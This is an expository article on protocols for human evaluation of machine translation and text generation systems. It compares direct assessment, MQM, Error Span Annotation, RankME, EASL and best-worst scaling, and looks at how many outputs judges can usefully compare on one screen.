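The correlations look almost perfect, partly because a single very bad system can produce a high value. In the Russian-to-English task, ONLINE-F came far behind the rest under both protocols. Among the other nine systems, the correlation is only about 0.78.

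The protocols agreed on which system was better in 242 of 264 pairs (92%). Of the 22 disagreements, 15 were between systems in the same significance cluster of the ranking. Three of the other seven involved PROMT's Russian-to-English system, which placed ninth in the ranking but fifth for adequacy. It was also ninth for fluency, so the researchers who ranked the translations probably penalised awkward English that the adequacy judges had been told to overlook.

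This is good evidence that a filtered crowd can reproduce the researchers' order, but weaker evidence that the order was right, because both groups saw the same references and could have made the same mistakes.

In 2017 WMT made direct assessment its official method, using both researchers and crowd workers as judges. Microsoft used its own version to decide which translation systems to release. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues analysed scores from Microsoft's evaluations, which covered 4,380 systems and 2.3 million sentences, although each evaluation usually compared two to four systems. The method also spread beyond translation. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), crowd workers chatted with a system and then rated the conversation from 0 to 100 on seven criteria.

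### Drifting standards, missed errors and noise

Judges who see one output at a time can't compare outputs on the screen, but they still remember what they have just read. A clumsy but intelligible translation may seem worth 80 after thirty garbled ones and 50 after thirty good ones. The slider does little to prevent this because it has no description of what a 70 means. Mixing outputs from all the systems into every batch spreads this drift fairly evenly across systems, which protects their ranking more than their absolute scores.

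In 2022, WMT began adding descriptions of quality levels to the scale, an approach known as SQM (Scalar Quality Metrics). Kocmi and colleagues say that this increased agreement between judges, so some of the earlier disagreement probably came from judges using the slider differently.

Untrained judges also miss errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which crowd workers tolerated subtle mistakes more than professional translators did, and others in which professionals could distinguish human translations from machine ones but crowd workers couldn't. The quality checks do little to catch this problem, because they only test whether judges notice translations that were deliberately and severely damaged. The problem matters more as systems improve, because more of the differences between them are subtle.

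Single scores are noisy as well. Bojar, Graham and Kamran collected at least 15 scores for each output when they needed a reliable score for that output alone. For five language pairs they didn't have enough scores, so they turned pairs of scores for the same source sentence into better-or-worse judgements. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 25 points, which discarded 53% of the 91,140 pairs.

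Average scores are much steadier than individual ones. *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Graham, Ma and colleagues, 2017) repeated a direct assessment of translated documents, and the two sets of results had a correlation above 0.9.

By 2023 there were signs that direct assessment makes errors that favour particular systems, which averaging can't remove. The human translation came first in only two of eight language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues count this against the method and suggest that it is too sensitive to fluency and style. Problems with fluency and style made up 60% of the errors that experts marked in the English-to-German human translation. The criticism assumes that the human translation is the best, which is a less safe assumption than it was in 2010.

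### Marking errors before scoring

One response is to make judges point to what is wrong. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professionals mark the type and severity of each error, grew out of quality control in the translation industry. Freitag, Foster and colleagues proposed the usual formula for turning the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

A passage with one major error and two minor ones scores −7. The score has no lower limit and depends on length. If a passage with two major errors scores −10, two copies of it in a row score −20, though the translation is no worse.

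Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per passage as direct assessment, because it takes longer and trained experts can cost twice as much as ordinary bilingual judges. But MQM separated systems better when judges evaluated whole paragraphs translated from English to German, where direct assessment left many systems in a single significance cluster.

The marks are not very repeatable. When Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM judges to mark the same texts again two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped with an earlier mark. Only 8% also had the same severity and detailed type. Since this formula treats all error types alike, it seems wasteful to have experts choose a type that they often change later.

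In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the judge marks each error as minor or major but doesn't classify it by type. The marked errors stay visible when the judge gives the overall score. In one example, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated into German with a verb meaning "typed in". The judge marked the error and gave the translation 70.

In Kocmi and colleagues' English-to-German study, 8 bilingual judges and a separate panel of 10 translators used ESA, while 10 professionals used MQM. The median time per passage was 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM. Across the 78 system pairs, ESA agreed with WMT's original MQM experts on which system was better as often as the new MQM panel did.

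Direct assessment did clearly worse than both in this comparison, but its scores were from WMT's earlier campaign, which used different judges. Kocmi and colleagues did not repeat direct assessment with judges like those they hired for ESA, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from marking errors and how much from the judges. The gap was small for individual passages, where Kendall's tau with the original experts was 0.227 and 0.250 for the two ESA panels, 0.209 for direct assessment and 0.189 for the repeated MQM.

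The overall score is an important part of ESA. When the researchers ignored it and applied the MQM formula to the first panel's marks, tau fell from 0.227 to 0.170. Judges evidently noticed problems that they didn't mark. They gave passages with planted nonsense an average score of 52.6 and the intact versions 79.5, but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. The MQM panel marked it 76% of the time.

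Marking errors doesn't give judges a common standard either. The second ESA panel marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the first (1.00 against 0.45) but gave slightly higher scores (84.5 against 81.8). Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA judges agree more than MQM judges, both with each other and with their own earlier scores. The comparison of agreement between judges is uneven, because the two MQM panels used different software and saw the outputs in a different order. Judges' agreement with their own earlier scores was higher under ESA by Pearson correlation (0.403 against 0.189) but lower by Kendall's tau (0.149 against 0.207).

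For a large evaluation, ESA still seems the better choice, since it ranked the systems as well as MQM did in less time and without specialists, though the evidence comes from one language pair. WMT adopted ESA, and in the 2025 campaign professional judges used it for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated, and MQM for those two, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues. The contrastive evaluation that WMT planned for 2026 again shows competing outputs on the same screen.

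## Rank-based magnitude estimation: scoring several outputs against a reference

A five-way ranking shows which outputs are better but not by how much, and a judge who scores one output at a time may be influenced by the outputs that came before. Rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME) tries to combine the strengths of both protocols. The judge sees several outputs for one item together and scores each relative to a reference output with a fixed score.

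### From loudness to sentences

Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. An experimenter plays a tone and calls its loudness 10. If the next tone seems twice as loud, the listener answers 20, and if it seems half as loud, 5. In 1957 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published a body of data in support of a power law:

ψ = k × Iᵃ

I is the physical intensity, ψ is the strength of the sensation, *a* depends on the kind of stimulus, and k here is a constant that sets the units. If *a* is 0.5, a stimulus has to become four times as intense to feel twice as strong.

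Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, traces the use of magnitude estimation in linguistics to Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace, who argued in 1996 that it could measure how acceptable a sentence sounds. The judge reads a reference sentence with a fixed score, say 100, then gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. The scale has no upper end, so a judge who has already given a high score can still give a higher one to a much better sentence.

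Because the scores are ratios, it makes sense to average their logarithms. If one judge gives an output 200 and another gives it 50, the ordinary average is 125, which suggests the output is better than the reference. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling and the halving cancel out, and the average is 100.

An experimenter can compare a listener's answers with the measured intensity of a tone, but no instrument measures how good a sentence is, and it isn't obvious what "twice as natural" would mean. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments* suggests that many of the mathematical reasons for using magnitude estimation on sentences do not hold, though it offers other reasons that do. Linguists who compared the technique with yes-or-no questions and seven-point scales found it no more informative.

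### One screen, from scores to pairwise results

In plain magnitude estimation, the judge compares one output with the reference. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) also had judges score all the outputs for an item relative to each other. The systems they evaluated turned a short list of facts about a restaurant or pub into a sentence or two.

Suppose the facts are that The Wrestlers is cheap and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5. The reference, with a fixed score of 100, says that prices are low but customers don't rate the place highly. A judge might score four invented outputs like this:

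| Output | Score | Score / reference | Logarithm (base 10) | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The Wrestlers is cheap, but customers give it only 1 out of 5." | 120 | 1.2 | 0.08 | B, C, D |
| B: "The Wrestlers is cheap and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5." | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | C, D |
| C: "The Wrestlers is cheap with rating 1 out of 5." | 90 | 0.9 | −0.05 | D |
| D: "The Wrestlers is cheap." | 30 | 0.3 | −0.52 | none |

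The four scores imply six pairwise results. An ordinary ranking would give the same six, but wouldn't show that C is nearly as good as B while D is far behind. The scores also show that this judge thinks A is better than the human-written text, so they give some idea of absolute quality, provided the reference is good.

Another judge might give the same outputs 300, 100, 50 and 5. The pairwise results would be the same, but this judge would influence an average much more, even after taking logarithms. Organisers therefore have to standardise each judge's scores, as in direct assessment, or use only the order.

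### The 2018 experiment

Novikova and colleagues took the first 100 outputs from each of three systems, Slug2Slug, TGen and Sheffield NLP, and had three crowd workers judge each output. Automatic scores suggested that Slug2Slug and TGen were similar and that Sheffield NLP differed more from both, so they could test both a small difference and a larger one.

The judges used a six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation or RankME. They rated informativeness (does the output give all the useful facts?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall quality. Some judges rated all three in one task, while others rated each in a separate task and saw no list of facts when rating naturalness. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between judges.

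| Criterion | How judges rated it | Six-point scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Together with the others | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality | Together with the others | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quality | Separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Together with the others | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
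| Informativeness | Separately | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME had the highest agreement on every criterion when judges rated each one separately. When they rated all the criteria together, its agreement was poor for naturalness and quality. For quality, separating the criteria improved agreement more than changing the scale did. It raised the six-point scale's ICC from 0.02 to 0.41, and switching to RankME then added 0.27. For informativeness, the six-point scale reached 0.93 even when judges rated the criteria together, perhaps because a missing fact is easy to spot. Novikova and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small gaps such as 0.79 against 0.82 mean little.

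Asking about each criterion separately also lowered the Spearman correlation between naturalness and quality, from 0.28 to −0.04 under RankME and from 0.54 to −0.01 on the six-point scale. Novikova and colleagues count this as a success, because a system can be fluent and still leave out facts. But they told judges to consider fluency when scoring quality, so a correlation near zero is odd. Perhaps most outputs were fluent enough for naturalness to make little difference, or the naturalness scores were mostly noise.

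With separate questions, only RankME distinguished all three systems on quality, ranking Slug2Slug first, TGen second and Sheffield NLP third. On informativeness, plain magnitude estimation distinguished all three, while RankME did not distinguish Slug2Slug from TGen. Only the six-point scale found a significant difference in naturalness, placing TGen below the other two, but its ICC for naturalness was only 0.12. Without a true order to check against, it is unclear which of these rankings was right.

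The RankME experiment compared only three systems, so it cannot show how the method scales. Each judge could see all three at once, so every screen compared every pair, and no system could be rated lower because it happened to appear with stronger ones. With 21 systems, a screen of five covers only 10 of the 210 pairs, and the judge has more to read than on a screen of three.

### Agreement and the reference score

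A later experiment on dialogue also compared only three systems, but with many more judges. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019), 40 crowd workers per protocol judged the readability and coherence of replies to 50 Reddit conversations. In the RankME version, a human reply had a fixed score of 100, and judges could give the systems' replies any score from 0 to 999.

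The ICC for readability was 0.95 under RankME, 0.75 when judges only ordered the replies, and 0.59 on a six-point scale. For coherence, the figures were 0.92, 0.80 and 0.77. These ICCs probably describe the average of 40 judges, which makes them look better than the 2018 figures. If so, a single judge's ICC for readability would be about 0.32 under RankME and less than 0.04 on the six-point scale. RankME took longer, at 43 minutes on average compared with 33 for the six-point scale.

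Under RankME, however, readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for ordering and 0.10 for the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number one has just seen, which here would be the 100. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) notes that earlier work had not examined how far anchoring affects consistency, so anchoring might also account for some of RankME's advantage in 2018.

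One of Santhanam and Shaikh's results counts slightly against this explanation. In another version, a formula calculated the reference's score, so it varied from item to item. All the judges still saw the same numbers, so if they had mainly copied the number on the screen, they should have agreed at least as much as before. Instead, the ICC fell to 0.83 for readability and 0.81 for coherence. Judges may have formed one overall impression of each reply and used it for both scores, in which case separate tasks would help.

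Under RankME, judges who had rated dialogue systems before agreed less about readability than newcomers did, with an ICC of 0.38 compared with 0.95. However, there were only seven experienced judges and 33 newcomers, and the smaller group size would by itself lower the experienced judges' ICC.

### A field of 21 systems

The same researchers used RankME to compare many more systems in their E2E (end-to-end) challenge, where teams built systems for the restaurant task. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. After some teams withdrew, each remaining team chose one or two systems for human evaluation, for a total of 20 plus the baseline, TGen.

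Crowd workers scored five randomly chosen outputs for the same facts, with separate tasks for naturalness and quality. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports 4,239 five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. That works out to about 1,009 naturalness scores and 709 quality scores per system. Each pair of systems was compared directly about 202 times for naturalness and 142 times for quality. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) puts the total cost at $314, less than a cent per score.

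The final ranking used only the order of the scores, not their size. The organisers converted the scores on each screen into ten pairwise wins, losses or ties and fed these to TrueSkill, the rating method that WMT had also used. The challenge therefore tested five-way ranking and provides little evidence of whether the size of the scores was meaningful.

Two sample screens in the 2019 report suggest that using only the order of the scores was sensible. On both, a system called SHEFF2 described a coffee shop as a pub and came last of the five. It scored 82 on one screen and 20 on the other, where it had also left out the customer rating. That omission may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. No output on the four sample screens scored above 100, so some judges may have treated the open-ended scale as if it stopped there.

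The organisers ran TrueSkill 200 times on random samples of the comparisons and noted the range of ranks that each system occupied in at least 95% of the runs. They then grouped systems with overlapping ranges into clusters:

| Cluster | Systems, quality | Systems, naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (SLUG) | 1 (SHEFF2) |
| 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

Dušek and colleagues describe all the systems in a second cluster as sharing second place, which is misleading. In the quality ranking, TUDA ranked between 2nd and 4th and HARV between 11th and 14th, but they share a cluster because a chain of overlapping ranges connects them. Of the 78 pairs in that cluster, 46 have ranges that don't overlap. The judgements therefore distinguish many more systems than the five clusters suggest, although the exact order of close neighbours remained uncertain.

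A clear winner is a system that kept first place in at least 95% of the runs. This makes it unlikely that the win depended on which comparisons were sampled, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that most of the judges shared.

A stable result can still mislead a developer. SHEFF2 ranked first for naturalness but was in the bottom cluster for quality. Its outputs averaged 17 words, compared with 24 for the human-written texts, and crowd workers who checked them against the facts found only 26% complete and correct. The naturalness judges hadn't seen the facts, so they couldn't know what was missing. Their judgment of naturalness may have been right, but a developer who relied on it alone would have chosen one of the least informative systems.

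Workers also made errors when checking outputs against the facts. They reported missing or added information in 26% of TUDA's outputs, while a program that searched for the expected phrases found no such errors. TUDA filled in handwritten templates, which should be easy for such a program to check, so the workers were probably wrong in many of these cases.

All three systems from the 2018 experiment took part in the challenge, with Sheffield NLP apparently entered as SHEFF2. Their quality ranking was unchanged, with SLUG first, TGen second and SHEFF2 third. For naturalness, the 2018 experiment showed no significant difference between them using RankME, but the challenge separated all three. The challenge had more naturalness scores per system (about 1,009, up from 300) but fewer direct comparisons of each pair (about 202, down from 300). Comparisons with the other 18 systems probably helped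 to separate these three, so judgements spread over more pairs in a larger field are not entirely wasted.

### EASL: choosing what to compare

In the challenge, the five outputs on a screen were chosen at random. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) describes EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels), a protocol that uses earlier scores to choose what judges see next. Judges also score five items on one screen, but on a scale from 0 to 100, and no reference output has a fixed score.

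For each thing that judges are scoring, a program keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. It converts each new score to a number *s* between 0 and 1, then adds *s* to α and 1 − *s* to β. The estimate and its variance are:

estimate = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

After scores of 60, 70 and 80, α is 3.1 and β is 1.9. The estimate is 2.1/3 = 0.70, which is the average score, and the variance has fallen from 0.083 to 0.039. EASL's estimates are therefore no more sophisticated than those of direct assessment, and the two methods differ instead in which outputs judges see together.

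In each round, the program picks the 20% of items with the highest variance. It shows each one on its own screen with four other items, favouring those with similar estimates. Under Sakaguchi and Van Durme's settings, when the variances are 0.04, an item 10 points away is about 3.3 times as likely to appear as one 50 points away. This helps avoid comparisons whose result is obvious.

The variance doesn't reflect disagreement between judges. Scores of 0 and 100 produce the same α and β as two scores of 50, so the program doesn't prioritize an output that some judges score high and others score low.

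Sakaguchi and Van Durme first tested EASL on 150 verbs, asking people how common each one was. A large collection of texts supplied the true frequencies, so this test had the correct answers that evaluations of AI systems usually lack. Two rounds of EASL ordered the verbs about as accurately as three direct-assessment scores per verb, a saving of a third. For 150 political statements, which people placed on a scale from conservative to liberal, four rounds did about as well as six direct scores, the same saving.

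The political statements also show that pairwise results alone give the order of items but not how close they are to the ends of the scale. On a scale from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal), earlier judges had put "the republicans are useless" at 100 and "democrats are corrupt" at 0. A ranking-only version of the method estimated 75.8 and 29.9, while EASL gave 91.9 and 7.4.

The third test used ten German-to-English systems from WMT's 2016 campaign. When there were few scores, EASL matched WMT's direct-assessment ranking more closely than new direct-assessment scores did. Unlike the verb test, the political and translation tests had only earlier human judgements to compare with.

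Sakaguchi and Van Durme did not test screens of five randomly chosen outputs with the same scale, so it is unclear whether EASL saved effort by showing outputs together or by choosing them well. They regard RankME as a version of EASL that collects its judgements in one batch. If most of the saving came from careful selection, RankME with randomly chosen outputs would not save as much effort.

Showing outputs together does not always save work. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared a slider for single items with iterated best-worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst from a small set. The results were similar, but the slider took much less work because each extra round of best-worst scaling covered the whole collection again. This is only weak evidence against RankME and EASL, because their judges score every item they read, while judges in best-worst scaling record only two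 choices per screen.

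## How many outputs a judge can compare on one screen

In 2011, Bojar and colleagues advised showing fewer outputs at once, but every screen in the data they relied on had five. A 2026 translation experiment varied the number from one to four. Knowing why extra outputs might help or hinder a judge makes the experiment's results easier to interpret.

### What judges gain from seeing several outputs

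Showing several outputs on one screen saves reading time, because a judge scoring three translations of a paragraph has to read the source only once instead of three times. It can also help the judge notice mistakes. If one translation says that a contract runs for fifteen years and another says fifty, the judge will check the source, but might not have questioned either number on its own.

Seeing several outputs also shows the judge what range of quality to expect. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new (about $24 versus $20), while students who saw both offered more for the larger one. The $4 gap could have been chance, but the overall reversal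 was highly significant. Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so without a comparison they judge by the cover's condition.

Similarly, a typo is easy to spot in a single AI answer about a medicine, but a missing side effect is hard to spot until another answer mentions it. If Hsee's result carries over to text, judges who see outputs side by side will give more weight to completeness. Whether this improves the evaluation depends on its purpose. Users normally see one answer, so side-by-side judging may reward differences they would never notice. But a missing side effect can hurt a user who doesn't notice it, and side-by-side judging is more useful in that case.

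Another of Hsee's experiments suggests a way to get some of this benefit with one output on the screen. Students priced two CD changers, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the low-distortion machine, but among students who saw only one, the machine that held more discs got the higher offers. Hsee told another group that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, and this group offered more for the low-distortion machine whether they saw one machine or both. A clear description of what good and bad outputs look like might similarly help a judge who scores outputs one at a time.

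These experiments compared only two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversal, so results for pairs may not hold for larger sets.

### Memory and attention

Comparing outputs also takes working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a short time. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items and Nelson Cowan later put it at about four "chunks", which are groups that a person remembers as a unit, such as the digits 911. The limit also depends on the material. People can hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people consistently recalled about three chunks when researchers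 prevented them from silently repeating the words.

These experiments test memory for things people can no longer see, whereas outputs stay on the screen, so they don't show that a judge can compare three or four outputs. The judge does have to remember what they have found, such as which output dropped a clause and which got a name wrong, and three outputs with two faults each already make six findings. Marking errors in the text should help, because the marks stay visible. The memory research is therefore a good reason to expect judges to have trouble as k grows, but it doesn't show at what number the trouble starts.

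Judges might also skim a crowded screen, perhaps reading the first output carefully and the last one hardly at all. They might mark an average output down because it appears beside an excellent one.

### From one translation to four

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) adapted Error Span Annotation to show several translations of a document in columns. Scores now go up in steps of 5, each of five quality levels has a description, and judges can return to earlier screens to change their answers.

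The researchers used 97 segments, each up to about a paragraph long, from 38 documents in the English-to-Japanese task at WMT 2025. The documents included news, social media posts and narrated videos. Nine machine translation systems and one professional translator had translated them. Two duplicates brought the total to twelve translations, which divides evenly into screens of one, two, three or four. For any one document, a judge saw all twelve translations with the same number on each screen. The judges were professional translators, and a different group of them repeated every evaluation.

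| Outputs per screen (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per translated segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Disagreement between judges (points) | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Disagreement of judges with themselves (points) | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Stability | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gap between best and worst system (points) | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |

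Disagreement is the mean absolute error, and stability is the average Kendall's tau between rankings based on part of the data and the ranking based on all of it. The last row is calculated from the systems' published averages.

Judging twelve translations of 97 segments would take about 25 hours at one per screen and about 17 hours at three. Nearly all of that saving came from adding the second translation. The total time per source segment, calculated from the time per translation, was 78 seconds with one translation on screen, 111 with two, 161 with three and 237 with four. The second translation added 33 seconds, the third 50 and the fourth 76, almost as long as a translation took on its own. If the only effect of sharing a screen were that judges read the source once, each extra translation would have added the same amount of time. Judges probably spent the additional time going back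 and forth between columns.

Zouhar and colleagues say that the pattern was the same for all types of material, but social media posts were quickest at k = 2 (39 seconds) and took as long at k = 3 as at k = 1 (about 55 seconds). News and videos were quickest at k = 3.

The experiment gives no sign that mistakes in one translation helped judges find mistakes in another. Judges marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations at once, and the average score over all ten systems rose from about 73 to between 77 and 80. They may have stopped marking trivial faults once they saw that every translation had some, or they may have read less carefully, which would also have saved time. The experiment didn't include planted errors, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

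Judges disagreed less at k = 3, but the systems' scores also moved closer together. The gap between the best and worst systems was 1.12 times the disagreement between judges at k = 1 and 1.10 times at k = 3, so each judgement was about as useful for ranking at k = 3 as at k = 1. The small variation in stability is consistent with this. Its highest and lowest values are 0.027 apart, which is equivalent to about 0.6 of one pair out of the 45 pairs that ten systems form.

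The number of outputs per screen had little effect on the final ranking. Screens of three and four produced the same order of all ten translations, and showing one output at a time reversed only 4 of the 45 pairs. Three of those four reversals involved the places just below the top two. The human translation came fifth when judges saw one output at a time and third when they saw three or four. Hsee's theory predicts this difference if the strengths of a good human translation are hard to appreciate when it is seen alone, though nobody knows which rank is more accurate.

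### Is three the right number?

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three outputs, which had the shortest time, the lowest disagreement between judges and the highest stability. Compared with two outputs, three saved only 1.7 seconds per translation and reduced disagreement by only 2 points. However, judges were most consistent with their own scores when shown four outputs, next most consistent with one, and by far the least consistent with two.

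There is no obvious reason why two outputs should be harder to score consistently than one or four. The odd result at k = 2 suggests that a difference of several points can come from which judges and documents happened to be in each condition. The design may also partly explain the good result at k = 4. If the software placed translations at random, a translation and its duplicate shared a screen in 3 cases out of 11 at k = 4, and the judge could see that they were identical. This never happened at k = 1.

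In a questionnaire after the experiment, the six judges gave the largest number of outputs they could handle at once as 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so a screen of three was too many for two of them. Nobody tried five, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly judgement deteriorates beyond four.

Better instructions may improve agreement about as much as extra outputs do. In a smaller trial with four systems and different judges, Zouhar and colleagues compared standard ESA with the new version, both with one output per screen. The new instructions and scale reduced disagreement between judges from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although judging took 11% longer. This 2.5-point reduction is close to the 3-point reduction between k = 1 and k = 3 in the main experiment. It also resembles what happened when Hsee told people the range for distortion.

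On this evidence, showing paragraph-length translations together is worthwhile because it saves nearly a third of the judges' time without making the ranking noticeably less stable. Three translations per screen is a sensible default, but two would work almost as well if the judges prefer it.

### Position, similarity and stronger neighbours

A translation's position on the screen made little difference to its score, so there is no sign that judges paid less attention to the last column than to the others. They may still have skimmed all the columns equally. The researchers shuffled the order anyway, so any remaining preference for one position would not consistently help the same system.

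Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores that the same translation received when shown alongside stronger and weaker translations. Stronger ones lowered its score by about half a point on average. The largest effect was 1.4 points, at k = 3, when they measured strength by the average score of the other translations.

This effect is small compared with the 19-point gap between the best and worst systems, but at k = 3, Mistral-Medium and an anonymous online service were only 0.1 points apart. Choosing the neighbours at random spreads the effect over all the systems. A developer who always showed version 7 beside the strongest version would lower version 7's score slightly each time.

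The researchers also thought that similar neighbours might lower a score, because a judge who finds a mistake in one translation knows where to look in the next. They measured similarity by overlap in characters and found an average effect of only −0.2 points. But the effect varied with the number of translations on the screen (k). When they used average similarity to the other translations on the screen, it went from +0.4 points at k = 2 to −0.4 at k = 3 and −1.1 at k = 4. This may be chance, but it could matter when comparing checkpoints of one model, because their answers may share most of their wording. The translations in this experiment came from different developers and were probably less alike.

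### Best-worst scaling and larger sets

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, judges pick only the best and worst outputs on the screen. With four outputs, these two choices show which output is better in five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unranked against each other. With k outputs, they settle 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This is 7 of 10 pairs with five outputs but only 17 of 45 with ten, so the method suits small sets. An output's final score is the share of times judges picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

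Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Some rated one term at a time on a nine-point scale, while others picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. The researchers then split each set of answers at random into two halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

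Best-worst scaling matched the rating scale's reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many answers. But each answer required reading four terms, so people read each term 12 times on average, compared with 10 times for the ratings. This hardly matters for single words, but with texts that take a minute to read, best-worst scaling would have taken longer to reach the same reliability. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort or try sets of other sizes. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used the method with four pairs of sentences at a time.

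*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) tested larger sets directly, using squares instead of text. Crowd workers sorted 40 squares by size in groups of 5, 10 or 20. The combined order was perfect for groups of 5 and 10, but the work took about 0.3 hours with groups of 5 and more than an hour with groups of 10, because fewer people accepted the tasks. The researchers gave up on groups of 20 after several hours. They paid one cent per task whatever the group size, so workers may have been objecting to the pay as much as to the difficulty.

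When workers instead rated each square on a seven-point scale, the resulting order had a Kendall's tau of only 0.78 with the true order. But rating took only 8 tasks, while comparing groups of five took 78. The researchers got a perfect order for about half the cost of full comparison by starting with the rated order and having workers compare small groups from it.

People can see the size of a square at a glance, so their accuracy in judging ten squares is little evidence that they can judge ten paragraphs. Images are probably harder to compare than squares and easier than paragraphs. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three trained judges rank images from six systems, but did not test whether fewer images would have been better.

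### Twelve signals in a listening test

Audio engineers routinely compare more outputs at once than translation researchers do. Their standard method, MUSHRA, comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and developers of synthetic speech also use it. The listener can switch instantly between an original recording and each system's processed version of it, then scores every version from 0 to 100.

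ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) recommends at most 12 signals in a trial. Three of them are checks (a hidden copy of the original and two deliberately degraded versions, called anchors), which leaves room for nine systems. Organisers with more than nine systems may have to divide them between trials.

The argument for hearing the systems together is similar to the argument for comparing translations side by side. If listeners compare each system only with the original, all the systems may sound clearly worse, and listeners may miss small differences between them. In the ITU's experience, listeners form a rough impression, sort the signals and then score them. They therefore produce a ranking as well as ratings, much as in RankME.

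Twelve is manageable partly because the clips are short. The ITU recommends about 10 seconds, to avoid tiring listeners and to stop the beginning or end of a clip from dominating their judgement. Twelve clips therefore last about two minutes, as long as it takes to read one 500-word chat answer at 250 words a minute. Listeners can also replay the same half-second from two systems, whereas two chat answers to the same question may have no sentence in common. The ITU also recommends asking about only one quality per trial, since several questions can confuse or overburden listeners. Novikova and colleagues saw a similar problem when judges rated naturalness and quality together.

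MUSHRA needs an undamaged original, which an open-ended chat prompt doesn't have. ITU (2019) describes a related method for cases with no reference, which is closer to judging chat answers.

### Long chat answers

Researchers do not seem to have tested more than two long chat answers per screen with everything else held constant. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring one output at a time with choosing between two, using AI judges supervised by people, and left screens of three or four outputs to future research. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with one or two outputs.

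Even two outputs can be a lot to read. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest judge to 418 for the slowest. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require about 555 words a minute and leave no time for the ratings, so the fastest judge was probably skimming. The judges' pace stayed steady throughout the study, but that doesn't rule out skimming.

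Judges can be inconsistent even when they compare only two answers side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons of two chat answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). A screen of four answers contains six such comparisons, and many of the differences will be slight if the answers come from versions of one model.

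 In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the researchers responded to this inconsistency by using only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

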